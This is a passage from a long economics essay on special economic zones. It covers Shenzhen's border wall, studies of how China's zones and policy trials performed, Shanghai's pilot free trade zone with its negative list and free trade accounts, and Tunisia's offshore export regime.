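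In an order dated 6 January 2018, the State Council approved a request from Guangdong's government to abolish the line so that the city could be integrated. It told local officials to use the opportunity to improve land use, public transport and the environment. Leng says in *Bring down that wall* that the barrier had come down two years earlier, but Shenzhen Daily reported that more than 80 kilometres of barbed wire still had to be removed. Leng adds that demolition had been under way for years, so crews had probably cleared the checkpoints and left stretches of fence in the hills.

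The authority that had approved the boundary also removed it, so the opening was deliberate. It was also easy, because the boundary no longer protected any tax or legal privilege.

### What the wall cost the zone

A fence can still do harm after it stops protecting anything, and Gu, Hu and Li tried to measure how much in their study of what they call the Shenzhen Wall. The study is a university working paper from May 2026, marked as a preliminary draft, so the numbers may change.

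The study divided the city into 7,550 squares, each 500 metres across, and counted the firms and workers in each one. It fitted a separate curve on each side of the wall, relating these counts to distance from the wall, and measured the gap between the two curves at the wall. If nothing else changes suddenly there, the gap is the effect of being on one side rather than the other.

The researchers found more jobs on the outside than on the inside, even though taxes were lower inside. They report the gap in log points, so a coefficient of *b* converts to a percentage difference of (e^*b* − 1) × 100.

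| Census year | Extra employment just outside, log points | As a percentage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.656 | 93% | 31% to 184% |
| 2008 | 0.649 | 91% | 39% to 163% |
| 2013 | 0.784 | 119% | 47% to 227% |

These percentages are rough, partly because the ranges are wide. The researchers also added one to every count, because some squares have no workers and zero has no logarithm. Going from no workers to one therefore adds 0.69 log points, about as much as the whole estimated gap. Part of the result may come from squares with no recorded jobs, such as hillsides, rather than from factories with twice as many workers. The employment estimates also use squares from the entire city, some almost 30 kilometres from the wall.

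The estimated jump in new firms, which uses only squares within 10 kilometres, depends heavily on the choice of curve. It is 19% with the researchers' preferred curve, 35% with a straight line and 66% with a quadratic.

Their explanation is access to labour. A factory outside the wall could hire migrants who lived nearby, whereas one inside needed workers with passes who were willing to make a detour and stand in line. Several of their checks support this:

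- When they moved the wall two kilometres north or south on the map, the jump disappeared.
- It was larger in the flat west of the city than in the mountainous east, so hills are unlikely to be the cause.
- Firms doing processing work for foreign customers already favoured the outside before 1994, when Shenzhen stopped approving new projects of that kind in the zone.
- In November 2024, years after the checkpoints had gone, about 15% or 30% fewer people commuted across the old line than between similar places on the same side, depending on the statistical method.

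Other results are less convincing. The jump in new firms was about twice as large for labour-intensive industries as for capital-intensive ones, which is what the explanation predicts. But if we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also looked for jumps at eight ordinary district borders, where there should be none, and found clear jumps at two.

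The timing also raises doubts, because the employment gap was no smaller in 2013 than in 2004, even though passes had become much easier to get. The researchers think firms had clustered outside the wall by then and attracted others, which is plausible. Cheaper land in the outer districts might also have kept the gap open.

They then modelled the city as it was in 2024 with the wall put back. The detours alone cut Shenzhen's population of 18 million by 5%, and a 30-minute wait at each checkpoint raised the loss to 7.7%, or about 1.4 million people. Employment at firms inside the old zone fell by 11–18% and their wage costs rose by 4–9%, while employment outside fell by only 2–3%. The model assumes that workers can leave for equally good lives elsewhere in China, and it takes several of its settings from a study of Berlin, so the finding that firms inside the zone lose more is more believable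 than the exact percentages.

If that ranking is right, the wall ended up hurting the businesses whose privileges it had helped to protect. In 1981 the zone was small and had much to gain from being separate. Thirty years later it had outgrown its land and its supply of workers, and the remaining privileges were worth little, so even people who didn't believe in free markets had reason to want the checkpoints gone.

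### Planned or improvised?

The argument that Beijing meant to open up all along relies mostly on what Deng said in 1984. He told his colleagues that the guideline was "to open and not to close". Within weeks he had a list of more cities to open, and he described letting some areas get rich first as a cardinal policy. The 1981 programme for Shenzhen had also planned a sequence, with a clear boundary first and duty-free imports afterwards.

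Deng sounded much less certain once the money ran short. In January 1984 he had written that Shenzhen's experience proved the policy correct. In June 1985 he told Algerian visitors that it would be some time before anyone knew whether China was doing the right thing in Shenzhen, and that China could learn from the zone if it failed (*Reform and Opening To the Outside World Are A Great Experiment*, 1985). Foreign listeners wondered whether he had changed his mind. On 1 August he answered that the policy was correct and the zones were an experiment, and that the two statements did not contradict each other (*Special Economic Zones Should Shift Their Economy From A Domestic Orientation*, 1985).

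Deng may have been sure that China should open to the world but unsure whether these particular zones were the way to do it. Later events suggest that he had no detailed plan. He was surprised by Shenzhen's growth in 1992 and regretted leaving out Shanghai, and his government opened fourteen cities one year and concentrated on four the next.

The wall looks even less planned. Workers were rebuilding parts of it in steel the year Deng came south to call for faster reform, and it lasted eight years longer than the zone's legal boundary. None of the 1980s documents discussed here sets conditions for removing it.

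So Beijing chose the direction deliberately, but worked out the order, the speed and the removal of the fence along the way. Deng did name one standard for Shenzhen. In August 1985 he said it could not count as a real special economic zone, or as developing properly, until its economy was geared to exports. In 1984, when Beijing offered the zone's terms to fourteen more cities, Shenzhen was still selling most of its output inside China.

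## How much the measured success of China's zones could prove

Deng Xiaoping judged Shenzhen in 1984 by what he saw there and what local officials told him. Economists have since had decades of data, and the main studies find that China's zones made their host cities richer. These findings don't show that the zones' rules would have worked anywhere, or that Beijing extended the rules because of the results. Rules that enrich one city may do little for a whole country, and a government can extend rules for political reasons whether or not they worked.

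### What a booming zone can hide

Suppose a city's exports double in the five years after it gets a zone. Some of its factories may have moved from a neighbouring city, in which case the country gained less than the city did. The city might have boomed without the zone because it had a good port. Or the government may have given it roads, cheap loans and capable officials, which it could not give every city at once. Shenzhen, for example, had Hong Kong next door, army engineers to build it and Deng's personal backing.

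Economists often deal with such problems by using a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in places that got a zone and subtract the change over the same years in places that didn't. Here are some invented figures for investment in two cities.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with a zone | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| City without a zone | 80 | 110 | 30 |

The zone's estimated effect is 60 − 30 = 30. The method compares changes, so it doesn't matter that the first city started out richer. But the estimate is right only if both cities would have gained the same amount without the zone. It could be wrong if the first city was already growing faster, so researchers check whether the two cities had been gaining similar amounts before the zone was set up.

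The method also misleads if the zone takes business from the city without one. Suppose each city would have gained 40 if neither had a zone. The zone attracts 10 of new investment and pulls another 10 away from the second city, which produces the figures in the table. The zone makes the first city 20 better off and the country 10 better off, but the estimate is 30. The investment that moved is counted twice, as growth in the first city and as missing growth in the second.

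### Did the zones enrich their own cities?

In *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, Jin Wang (2013) compared municipalities that created zones in earlier rounds with those that created them later. All of them eventually got a zone, so the two groups should be more alike than municipalities with zones and those that never had one. Her later summary, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019), reports that a municipality's own zone raised its foreign direct investment per person by 112% on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33%. Domestic investment did not fall, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living.

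Wang concludes that zones created more investment than they diverted. Whether that holds for the country as a whole depends on how many neighbours lost investment. Suppose a city and its neighbours each start with investment of 100, and the city gains 112 while each neighbour loses 33. The area gains 13 overall if there are three neighbours and loses 20 if there are four. This arithmetic doesn't refute Wang, because her 33% may combine the effects of several nearby zones, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to show whether total investment rose.

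Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2013) used total output, a broader measure than foreign investment, in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, a working paper published in a journal in 2016. They followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010, allowing for shocks that hit a whole province in a given year. In their basic estimate, a zone approved by the central government raised a city's GDP by about 12%. When they let the effect build up over time, it levelled off at roughly 20% after about ten years.

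That is a gain in the level of GDP, with no lasting change in growth. A city that ends up 20% richer after ten years has grown about 1.8% a year faster than it otherwise would have. According to the same paper, Shenzhen grew by 54% a year from 1980 to 1984. Either Shenzhen was very unlike the typical zone city, or most of its early boom had causes other than the zone.

Alder and colleagues worried that Beijing had picked cities that were about to do well anyway. They reran the test on inland provinces alone, where zones went largely to provincial capitals, and still found the effect. The chosen cities also hadn't been growing faster than others just before they got their zones. Local officials might have exaggerated GDP to make their zones look good, but electricity consumption and satellite measurements of light also showed a positive effect.

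These checks make the local effect hard to dismiss, but it doesn't apply to every zone. Alder and colleagues counted only centrally approved zones, which had more privileges than those set up by provinces. When they combined the two types, they found no statistically significant effect. They also saw no sign that zones drew economic activity away from the area around their own city, but could not rule out losses in other prefectures, the administrative areas a level below provinces.

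The third study, Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, is the most detailed. Jin Wang and two colleagues looked at the 682 zones that China established between 2005 and 2008, about 42% of all its zones. They matched zone boundaries to censuses of manufacturing firms from 2004 and 2008, covering more than 3.1 million firms, and compared villages inside the zones with villages outside. Two years after a zone opened, its area had, relative to places without one:

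- 58% more capital
- 49% more output
- 35% more jobs
- 29% more firms

They also estimated the programme's costs and benefits from 2006 to 2008. Firms, workers and landlords gained $22.60 billion, and firms' tax breaks cost $6.98 billion, for a net benefit of $15.62 billion, or about $23 million per zone. This estimate excludes other public support. Zones offered cheap land, much of which cities had taken from villages at below-market prices, and banks gave foreign-invested firms priority for loans. Counting these would reduce the net benefit, though it is hard to say by how much.

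Productivity in the zones rose by only 1.5% in the first year, so most of the extra output came from extra machines and workers. Lu and colleagues found little effect on firms close to the zones. But if a zone drew a factory away from another province, the loss would not show up near the zone. Wang warns that some of the new firms may be relocations by investors who changed their minds about where to build.

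So the first claim, that zones raised output in their own areas, has good support. It is less certain how much of that increase was a gain for China as a whole.

### Why later zones did less

Wang found that zones created later brought smaller benefits and caused larger distortions in where firms located. Wages also rose less in them. This is Wang's most useful finding for a government deciding whether to extend a zone's rules, because it means Beijing could not assume that later zones would help their cities as much as the first few had.

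Her explanation is that later zones were close substitutes for existing ones. In 1981, a foreign manufacturer choosing between Shenzhen and an ordinary Chinese city faced two very different sets of rules. Twenty years later, it could choose among many zones with similar terms, so another tax break might affect which zone got the factory without bringing an additional factory to China.

Another possible reason is that the early municipalities had better roads, ports, airports and telephone networks, which would have helped them with or without special rules. Another is that some of the early zones' rules had already spread, so a later zone offered firms less that they couldn't get elsewhere. Later zones could still be worthwhile, since the gains Lu and colleagues measured came from the latest wave they describe.

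The effect of extending a zone's rule to other cities depends on whether the rule helps a city in itself or only gives it an advantage over the others. A labour contract that lets a factory hire capable workers and dismiss poor ones still works if every city adopts it. A 15% tax rate attracts factories from other cities only while those cities charge more. If they all charge 15%, the country gains the factories that would otherwise have gone abroad or never opened, but it collects less tax from all the rest. A study of one low-tax zone can't separate these gains from factories that moved from other cities unless it also tracks the cities they left.

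Wang thinks Chinese zones did well largely because the institutions around them were poor. Better property rights or simpler approvals made a big difference to firms that had neither, and workers and capital could not easily move to wipe out the gain. This is a good argument for extending the zones' rules to the rest of the country, which lacked them too. It also means a zone loses much of its advantage once the rest of the country catches up.

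She is too sweeping when she argues that similar programmes in the United States and Europe tend to bring more costs than benefits because markets there already work well. Alder and colleagues cite research that found higher employment and wages, with a fairly small loss of efficiency, in American "Empowerment Zones", which are poor neighbourhoods given tax credits and subsidies.

### How China chose its trial sites

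Zones are only one of the ways China tests policies before applying them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025), a study of the wider practice, reports three problems. Most trials took place in favourable locations. Local politicians made efforts during trials that nobody repeated when the policy went national. The central government did not fully account for either of these when it judged the results.

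The figures here come from their 2021 working paper. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments conducted between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. China's main planning agency says that trial sites should be "fairly representative", but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places left out. A statistical test rejected the idea that the sites were chosen representatively in about half of the experiments, whereas chance alone would produce that result in one in ten.

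The bias toward rich places was no greater for complicated policies than for simple ones. That is evidence against one legitimate reason for starting there, which is that a wealthy city may have better administrators, who can give a complicated policy a fair trial. The bias was larger for policies that Beijing had not already scheduled for national use, which were the ones it had most to learn about.

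Politics explains nearly half of the bias. Officials who took part in a successful experiment were about 22% more likely to win promotion, but those who took part in a failed one were not. Cities ran more experiments when their leaders were young and junior enough to have a career ahead of them. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry ran about 29% more experiments there. Places with recent protests were less likely to get an experiment.

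Once an experiment began, local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area it covered, and ambitious leaders raised spending the most. When a policy went national, other places did not increase their spending in the same way. A trial of a school programme would therefore partly measure the effect of giving schools more money.

### From the trial to the whole country

Wang and Yang then compared how much policies raised economic growth at the trial sites with how much they raised it elsewhere after the national rollout. The later effect was 74% smaller, so a policy that added one percentage point to growth at the trial sites would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

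Richer sites and extra effort explain part of the fall, but some of it would probably occur even if Beijing chose sites by lottery. Policies needed Beijing's approval to reach the second stage, and it was more likely to approve those that seemed to do well. Some of those had just been lucky in the trial, and a government can't expect the same luck across the whole country.

The average also combines gains in some places with losses in others. One reform gave county governments more control over their finances. The first counties to adopt it were well off and benefited, but when poorer counties joined in later rounds, their economies did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that applying the reform everywhere would have produced no net gain. Beijing ended the experiment in 2015 without extending the reform nationwide.

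That outcome partly supports experimentation, because the trial eventually reached poor counties and the policy stopped there, though I can't tell whether their results were the reason. But if Beijing had decided after the first two years, when the counties involved were much richer than average, it would have seen mostly good results.

We can't simply apply the 74% to Shenzhen's rules. Some of the 633 experiments took place in experimental zones, and Wang and Yang name Shenzhen and Pudong as the best-known examples. But they point out that such zones tested many policies at once, so even a perfect measurement of Shenzhen's growth would not have shown which of those policies another city should copy. Shenzhen also differed from the typical trial site because it was rural and undeveloped. Its advantage was its location, which a comparison of pre-trial incomes would not capture.

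The best evidence that zones could work elsewhere is that Alder and colleagues found almost the same effect on GDP per person in inland cities as in coastal ones. A zone therefore did not need a port or a border with Hong Kong. This finding supports building zones in more cities, but it is weaker support for applying their rules everywhere, because the inland zones also had privileges that surrounding places lacked.

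Defenders of experimentation can fairly reply that a biased trial may still be better than none. Shaoda Wang himself makes this argument in The Economist's *China has a celebrated history of policy experiments* (2022), calling China's approach a "huge improvement" on adopting every central policy untested. His paper with Yang doesn't measure that benefit, but it reports that 46% of completed experiments never became national policy, so many unpromising ideas stopped early. Success at a favourable site is hard to interpret, but failure there is quite informative, since the policy is then unlikely to do better in a poor county with less money and less ambitious officials.

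In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) add to the case for local freedom. Using 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020, they found that about 80% of new policy ideas came from local governments. Policymaking became more centralised after 2013, and industrial policies imposed from above were an 18–22% worse fit for local industries. One example is wind farms built on central orders in provinces with little wind. They estimate that the costs of this centralisation were more than four times its benefits.

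But this is mainly an argument for letting places choose policies that suit them. Extending a zone's rules to the whole country can take that choice away, if the central government requires a province with no foreign factories to adopt a rule that worked in Shenzhen. The fourteen coastal cities opened in 1984 were in between, since Beijing set the tax terms and the cities decided which projects to pursue.

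### Did the evidence persuade Beijing?

One of Wang and Yang's tests bears on both whether Beijing extended policies because of trial results and whether it read those results correctly. They looked at trial counties that earned more from land because of interest rates and local terrain. This extra revenue had nothing to do with the policy on trial, yet doubling a county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

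Beijing does seem to respond to results, since lucky windfalls affected its decisions, but it also gives policies some of the credit for the luck. The effect is small, and much else influences the decision. For 31% of experiments, the central government had published a timetable for national use before the trial started. About 62% of those policies went national, compared with 36% of the others, counting trials still under way in both groups. In many trials, Beijing was evidently preparing for something it already intended to do, although a timetable did not guarantee that a policy would go national.

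A politician's advocacy also affects whether a policy spreads, at least between cities. Luo and colleagues found that other cities became about 40% less likely to adopt a policy once the politician who created it had left office there. The policy was no worse after he left, but he was no longer there to advocate for it. Cities whose leaders were competing for promotion also learned less from each other.

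The evidence that reached Beijing was much cruder than any of these studies. When it offered the fourteen cities similar terms in 1984, it could point to fast growth and foreign money in Shenzhen. The four original zones attracted 26% of China's foreign direct investment that year. Alder and colleagues say this success strengthened the reformers and softened the conservatives. The zones' success also answered doubts about whether foreign companies would come at all.

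The measured success of the zones could not show what would have happened to Shenzhen without one, or how the same terms would work in Tianjin. The earliest statistical study of the zones that Alder and colleagues discuss dates from 1993, after Beijing had extended the terms to much of the country. Their own data begin in 1988, so they include no years before Shenzhen became a zone or before the fourteen cities set up theirs in the mid-1980s.

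A defender could say that Beijing didn't need such a study because it only had to know that the zones had not been a disaster and that it could retreat if the next step went badly, as it did with ten of the fourteen cities in 1985. That is a reasonable way to make a reversible decision, but it works less well for changes that are hard to undo, such as selling land-use rights for 50 years.

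## Shanghai from 2013: rules tested in order to be copied

When Beijing opened a pilot free trade zone in Shanghai on 29 September 2013, it announced from the start that it aimed to spread the zone's rules. It had published no such plan when it fenced off Shenzhen. In a circular, the State Council asked the Shanghai zone for "replicable and extendable experience" that would serve the whole country. One of the zone's main rules, which let most foreign companies set up by filing a record instead of applying for approval, went national about three years later. The other big promise was freer movement of capital, which still depends on special accounts separate from the rest of the banking system.

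### A zone made from existing customs areas

China Daily's *Framework Plan for the China (Shanghai) Pilot Free Trade Zone* (2018) gives the government's plan in English. The plan combined four customs areas near Shanghai's ports and main airport, 29 square kilometres in all, so the second line for goods already existed. The trial was to run for two to three years. The government suspended the approval requirements in three foreign investment laws for three years from 1 October 2013, so someone would have to decide what to do when the suspension ended.

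Unlike Shenzhen's early rules, Shanghai's plan kept to the national tax system apart from modest concessions, such as letting firms spread the tax on certain asset gains over five years. This made its results easier to apply elsewhere, because they depended less on offering lower taxes than other cities. But Shanghai was rich and had experienced officials, so choosing it reflected the same bias towards favourable sites that Wang and Yang found in most Chinese policy trials.

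Company rules applied according to where a firm was registered, and firms registered in the zone could generally invest and do business outside it. By mid-2014 more than 12,000 firms had set up there, according to Shanghai Daily's *Shanghai FTZ eases foreign access to market, improves transparency*. That is over 400 per square kilometre, so many had probably come for the registration and kept their offices elsewhere.

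### The negative list

Before 2013, a German company that wanted to open a pump repair business in China could register only after officials had approved the project and then the company's contract and bylaws. Under a negative list, the company checks whether its industry is among those closed or restricted to foreigners. If it isn't, the company files a record with the city government and registers on the same terms as a Chinese firm.

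The first negative list disappointed investors. *Shanghai FTZ to relax 'negative list' on foreign investment* (Asia Today, 2013) reports that it contained 190 measures covering 1,069 types of business, and that critics said it mostly copied the existing catalogue of restrictions. CMS, a law firm, called the promised changes "just a kind of window dressing". Officials replied that they would relax the list the following year and revise it annually.

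The 2014 list had 139 entries, and Ai Baojun, the zone's director, said it had "broadened market access and improved transparency". Lu and Sweeney, two reporters who compared the lists, found that most of the cuts removed repeated rules. CMS's breakdown of the 51 missing entries supports their finding. Officials had merged 23 into other entries and dropped 14 because the activities were prohibited anyway, so only the other 14 cuts could have removed a real barrier.

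The critics were right about the list's contents, but "window dressing" understates the change in procedure. Officials could no longer reject an ordinary project just by withholding approval, because any restriction had to be on the list. Later versions were also much shorter.

| Edition | Where it applied | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Shanghai zone | 190 |
| 2014 | Shanghai zone | 139 |
| 2015 | Zones in Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangdong and Fujian | 122 |
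| 2017 | All pilot free trade zones | 95 |
| 2018 | All pilot free trade zones | 45 |
| 2019 | All pilot free trade zones | 37 |
| 2020 | All pilot free trade zones | 30 |
| 2020 | Rest of China | 33 |
| 2021 | All pilot free trade zones | 27 |
| 2021 | Rest of China | 31 |
| In force in 2026 | Rest of China | 29 |

Shanghai Daily reported that filing replaced case-by-case approval across China in October 2016, after trials in the three other zones. China Services Info's *Negative list for foreign investment in pilot FTZs* (2021) describes the two lists that followed, one for the zones and a slightly longer one for everywhere else. China still tends to lift restrictions in the zones first. The zones' 2021 list opened all manufacturing to foreign investors, according to China Daily's *China opens up wider in 2021* (2022), and the national list has since done the same.

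This opening was deliberate and came roughly on schedule. The evidence for it was thin, though, because the number of firms in the zone doesn't show how many would have stayed away under the old procedure. The trial could answer the narrower question of whether officials could run a filing system without losing control over who came in.

### Why a shorter list can still close a lot

The totals depend on what officials count. The State Council's *Special Administrative Measures for Foreign Investment Access to Pilot Free Trade Zones* (2017) divides its restrictions into 40 entries and 95 measures, and the total usually given for that year is 95.

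Entries also differ in how much of the economy they close to foreigners. Ten entries that each banned foreigners from an industry making up 1% of the economy would close 10% of it, while two entries that each covered 20% would close 40%. Some entries only limit foreign ownership. The first entry in the National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Commerce's *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access* (2021) requires a Chinese investor to hold at least 34% of certain agricultural businesses, so foreigners can still own up to 66%.

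Now that manufacturing is open to foreign investors, the remaining restrictions matter most in services, which receive over 70% of China's foreign direct investment. Services have opened slowly. The 2013 plan allowed wholly foreign-owned medical institutions in the Shanghai zone. In June 2026, according to Xinhua, wholly foreign-owned hospitals were still limited to a pilot in nine places, and the government was studying whether to add more.

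A company that gets past the list may still need a licence to operate. In China Daily's *China unveils new steps for opening-up* (2026), a vice-minister of commerce says attention is shifting to these "post-entry" problems. A short list also doesn't guarantee more investment. Foreign investment in China fell 8.6% in the first five months of 2026, although the number of new foreign-funded firms rose 5.3%. *Shanghai to Turn Foreign Investors' 'Wish List' into 'Service List'* (Yang, 2026) reports that foreign investment in Shanghai dipped to $16.06 billion in 2025. Weak demand or political tension could explain these falls, so they don't show that the list failed.

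Other Shanghai rules have spread quickly. Shanghai Daily's *New extensive plan to boost Shanghai FTZ opening up* describes a plan for the zone with 80 measures in seven areas, including digital trade and intellectual property. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to replicate Shanghai pilot FTZ measures nationwide* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the State Council ordered other zones, and in some cases the whole country, to copy 77 measures. The two sets may not match exactly, but when a government copies almost everything it tries, the trial looks more like the first stage of a rollout than a test. Many of these measures are procedural, as are most of the Hainan innovations copied elsewhere.

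### Free trade accounts

China lets companies pay for imports and exports fairly freely but restricts the capital account, which covers cross-border loans and investments. The 2013 plan allowed the zone to experiment with looser capital controls if the risks were controllable. The guidelines that the central bank issued that December also called for a model that other regions could copy (translated in the State Council's *PBOC releases opinions on financial measures*, 2014).

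The Shanghai zone's main tool was the free trade account, launched in May 2014. Firms registered in the zone, people who had worked there for more than a year, and foreign companies could open one. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai FTZ Finance* (2022) lists five types, each with its own code, including FTE for firms in the zone and FTN for foreign institutions. Mainland companies outside the zone could not open a free trade account, according to BTMU (2014), the Chinese arm of a Japanese bank.

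Under the guidelines, a firm's ability to move money out of its account depended on where the money was going.

| Destination | Rule for a firm in the zone |
|---|---|
| An account abroad | Free |
| Another free trade account | Free |
| The firm's own ordinary account in China | Only for approved purposes, such as trade payments, loan repayments and investment in real businesses |
| Someone else's ordinary account in China | Treated as a cross-border payment |

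The first two rows describe an open first line, and the last two describe a second line inside the banks' computer systems. The 2014 rules, summarised by Mizuho (みずほ銀行), tightly restricted transfers between a firm's own accounts. All transfers had to be in yuan. A firm could use a transfer to repay a loan only if the loan was in its own name and for more than six months, and the payment had to go straight to the lender.

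Banks kept separate books for these accounts and connected their systems to the central bank, which could monitor every transaction. They also had to balance their currency trades within the zone or abroad, as China Daily's *FTZ launches accounting unit for cross-border fund flow* (2014) explains. If a customer in the zone bought $10 million from a bank, the bank could not replace those dollars on the mainland market. Otherwise, heavy demand for dollars in the zone would have put pressure on the mainland exchange rate even if no customer had moved money across the second line.

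Here too the opening was smaller than investors had hoped. At first the accounts handled only yuan, and only for trade and direct investment. A business school survey found that financial firms had reservations about the detailed rules (Shanghai Daily, *More clarity needed for special accounts in FTZ*). Zhang Xin, a central bank official in Shanghai, said the accounts laid a foundation for convertibility but were "not equal to capital account liberalization" (Shanghai Daily, *Capital reform lets individuals and firms in FTZ open trade accounts*). He promised a review after six months.

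### Why filing spread and free capital did not

Extending the filing rule to another city doesn't create cheap goods to resell elsewhere. The German company that files in Shanghai gets a repair business, and its rivals in Chengdu can't use its registration to escape their own rules. Firms may register in Shanghai just to avoid approval at home, but they have no reason to once the rule covers Chengdu. The government can extend the rule one city at a time, though it gives up some control over new investors and some protection for domestic firms.

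Freedom to move capital is different because money itself can be resold. Suppose a company can borrow yuan abroad at 2% and invest them safely on the mainland at 4%. On 100 million yuan, it earns 2 million a year before costs. If the transfers and paperwork cost 50,000 yuan, the trade is profitable whenever the rate gap exceeds 0.05 percentage points. Smuggling the car in the earlier example stopped being profitable once the tariff fell to 10%, but it is much harder to shrink differences in interest rates, or expected changes in the exchange rate, enough to make moving money unprofitable.

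Many firms can also move money through one firm's account. A mainland company that wants to send 9 million yuan abroad might pay an account holder 10 million for advice worth 1 million. If the company's bank accepts the invoice, the account holder can send the other 9 million abroad freely. Limiting the accounts to a few thousand firms therefore doesn't limit leakage by itself. The second line works only if banks can tell real payments from disguised ones.

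Regulators have worried about this problem in offshore trade, where a Chinese firm buys goods in one foreign country and sells them in another. The goods never reach Chinese customs, so no customs record confirms that they exist. A 2020 notice, translated by SMBC, required both payments in such a deal to pass through the same free trade account.

A capital trial is therefore hard to interpret. If the second line holds, officials learn how a few supervised firms use their freedom, but not what would happen if savers across China could move their money abroad at once. If it leaks badly, the trial has begun to open the whole country's capital account without anyone having decided to open it. Extending the freedom nationally would remove the need for a second line, just as a national tariff cut does for goods. But the central bank would then find it very hard to hold the exchange rate steady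 while setting interest rates to suit the domestic economy.

China's foreign exchange reserves fell by more than $800 billion in 2015 and 2016 as money left the country, and the government tightened its controls on outflows. Better results from the Shanghai accounts would therefore probably not have led to national convertibility in those years.

Financial rules can spread when they limit the amount at stake. In February 2015 the central bank let ordinary firms use their accounts to borrow abroad, up to twice their paid-in capital and capital reserves, according to Mizuho. The central bank introduced a similar system of ceilings nationwide in 2016. A ceiling limits how much a firm can bring in, though the firm can still profit from cheap foreign loans.

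Leakage doesn't explain every rule that stayed in a few places, though. A foreign-owned hospital approved in Shanghai can't operate unnoticed in Chengdu, yet the government hasn't allowed such hospitals everywhere. Even a rule that is safe to copy can threaten domestic competitors or make regulators nervous.

### Freer accounts for fewer firms

An upgrade to Shanghai's free trade accounts in December 2025 lets selected firms send money abroad on their own instruction. *Shanghai’s Corporate Free Trade Accounts to Allow Direct Cross-Border Fund Transfers* (Chen, 2025) calls it the accounts' biggest upgrade in a decade.

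In June 2025 the central bank's Shanghai office published draft rules that kept the scheme narrow. A firm needed at least 200 million yuan in equity, 1 billion in annual revenue and 100 million in cross-border payments and receipts. It could hold an upgraded account at only one bank. As in Hainan, the freer first line came with a strict second one. The account could not exchange money with other parties' ordinary yuan accounts in China, or with the older free trade accounts of firms in the zone.

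*上海FT账户功能升级试点半年，跨境收付超1330亿元* (Lin, 2026) reports that 42 firms had moved more than 133 billion yuan through these accounts by late July 2026, an average of about 3.2 billion per firm. The total was less than 1% of the 20.38 trillion yuan of cross-border yuan business that Shanghai handled in the first half of the year alone. A central bank official nonetheless described the upgrade as a way to explore capital account convertibility.

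Other recent changes let firms do more offshore business. In June 2026 the central bank authorised six banks to trade offshore yuan, which circulates outside the mainland's controls, on a platform in the zone. Daily trading rose from about $1 billion to $17 billion, Xinhua reported. In Lingang, a newer part of the zone, officials extended a trial of simpler payments to cover all types of offshore business, not just offshore trade. City News Service's *China Businesses Benefit from Loosening of Offshore Trade Policies* reports that one trading company there no longer has to submit contracts and invoices for each deal, a check that used to take two or three days.

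A Lingang official described the arrangement to Xinhua as managing money onshore while operating offshore. Officials now promote it as a financial safe haven where Chinese companies expanding abroad could use Chinese banks and rely less on foreign ones. In 2013 the central bank had presented the accounts as a model for other regions to copy, but this new purpose gives Beijing a reason to keep them separate even if they work well.

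## Tunisia, Kaesong and Honduras: zones that stayed separate or were closed

Economic results did not decide what happened to the zones in Tunisia, Kaesong and Honduras. Like Shanghai's free trade accounts, Tunisia's tax regime for exporters stayed separate from the rules for the rest of the economy, and it did so for nearly half a century. The factory park that South Korea ran with North Korea at Kaesong lasted eleven years, and Honduras repealed the law behind its self-governing zones after nine years.

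### Tunisia's offshore exporters

In April 1972 Tunisia passed a law to attract firms that would manufacture for export. The government had recently abandoned state-led collectivisation after a decade and needed jobs and foreign currency. Like Mauritius, it gave special status to firms rather than places, so an "offshore" exporter could operate next door to an "onshore" factory that supplied local shops.

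The World Bank's *The Regulatory Environment for Private Sector Investment*, a chapter of its 2014 study of Tunisia, describes the terms under a 1993 investment code.

| | Offshore firms | Onshore firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | None for ten years, then half for another ten | Normal |
| Tax on the return from one extra investment | About 5% | About 31% |
| Imported materials and equipment | No duty | Normal duty, with some relief for exports |
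| Sales in Tunisia | Up to 30% of turnover, taxed normally | Unlimited |

The Bank calls the regime "an undeniable success" at attracting foreign investors and creating jobs. Offshore firms made up about 45% of industrial companies and provided 75% of industrial jobs. The World Bank's *An Economy Performing Below its Capacity*, another chapter of the study, adds that they produced 72% of exports and employed about a third of all wage earners in 2010. Tunisians owned many of the offshore firms, although one chapter puts the share near 40% and the other near 60%.

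Onshore firms stayed behind high barriers. The average tariff was still 30% in 2002, and the Bank estimated that rules requiring prior authorisation for investment affected more than 60% of the economy. This arrangement made sense at first because the exporters earned foreign currency, tariffs gave local industry time to grow, and neither side threatened the other, much as in Mauritius.

Over time the barriers came to benefit particular people. Relatives and associates of Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, president from 1987 until the 2011 revolution, owned businesses in the restricted sectors, and the World Bank says these "cronies" captured the profits. Ben Rouine (2015), in *All in World Bank*, complains that the Tunisian media repeated the findings of the Bank's separate study of the Ben Ali family without examining the Bank itself. The Bank favours deregulation, which is a reason to check its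 remedies, but it had little motive to exaggerate how well the offshore firms had done.

### A light that travelled through Marseille

Offshore firms could legally sell some of their output in Tunisia, but only 39% ever did. The Bank interviewed Walid Benamor, whose company makes alarms and lighting in Nabeul. One of his lights contains more than 40 imported components. To sell it to a Tunisian customer, he would have had to give customs the import papers for every component, then wait several weeks while officers worked out the unpaid duty on each.

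Benamor sold the lights to a trading company in Marseille instead. The trader shipped them back to customers in southern Tunisia as European imports, subject to little duty. Benamor estimated that the detour cost his company €100,000 a year, a fifth of its sales.

Benamor's light shows that charging duty only on the imported parts is burdensome when a product has 40 parts and customs is slow, though that rule looked the fairest in the pump example. Tunisia had also been removing tariffs on European industrial goods under a trade agreement, so the second line was now harder to cross than the country's border with Europe.

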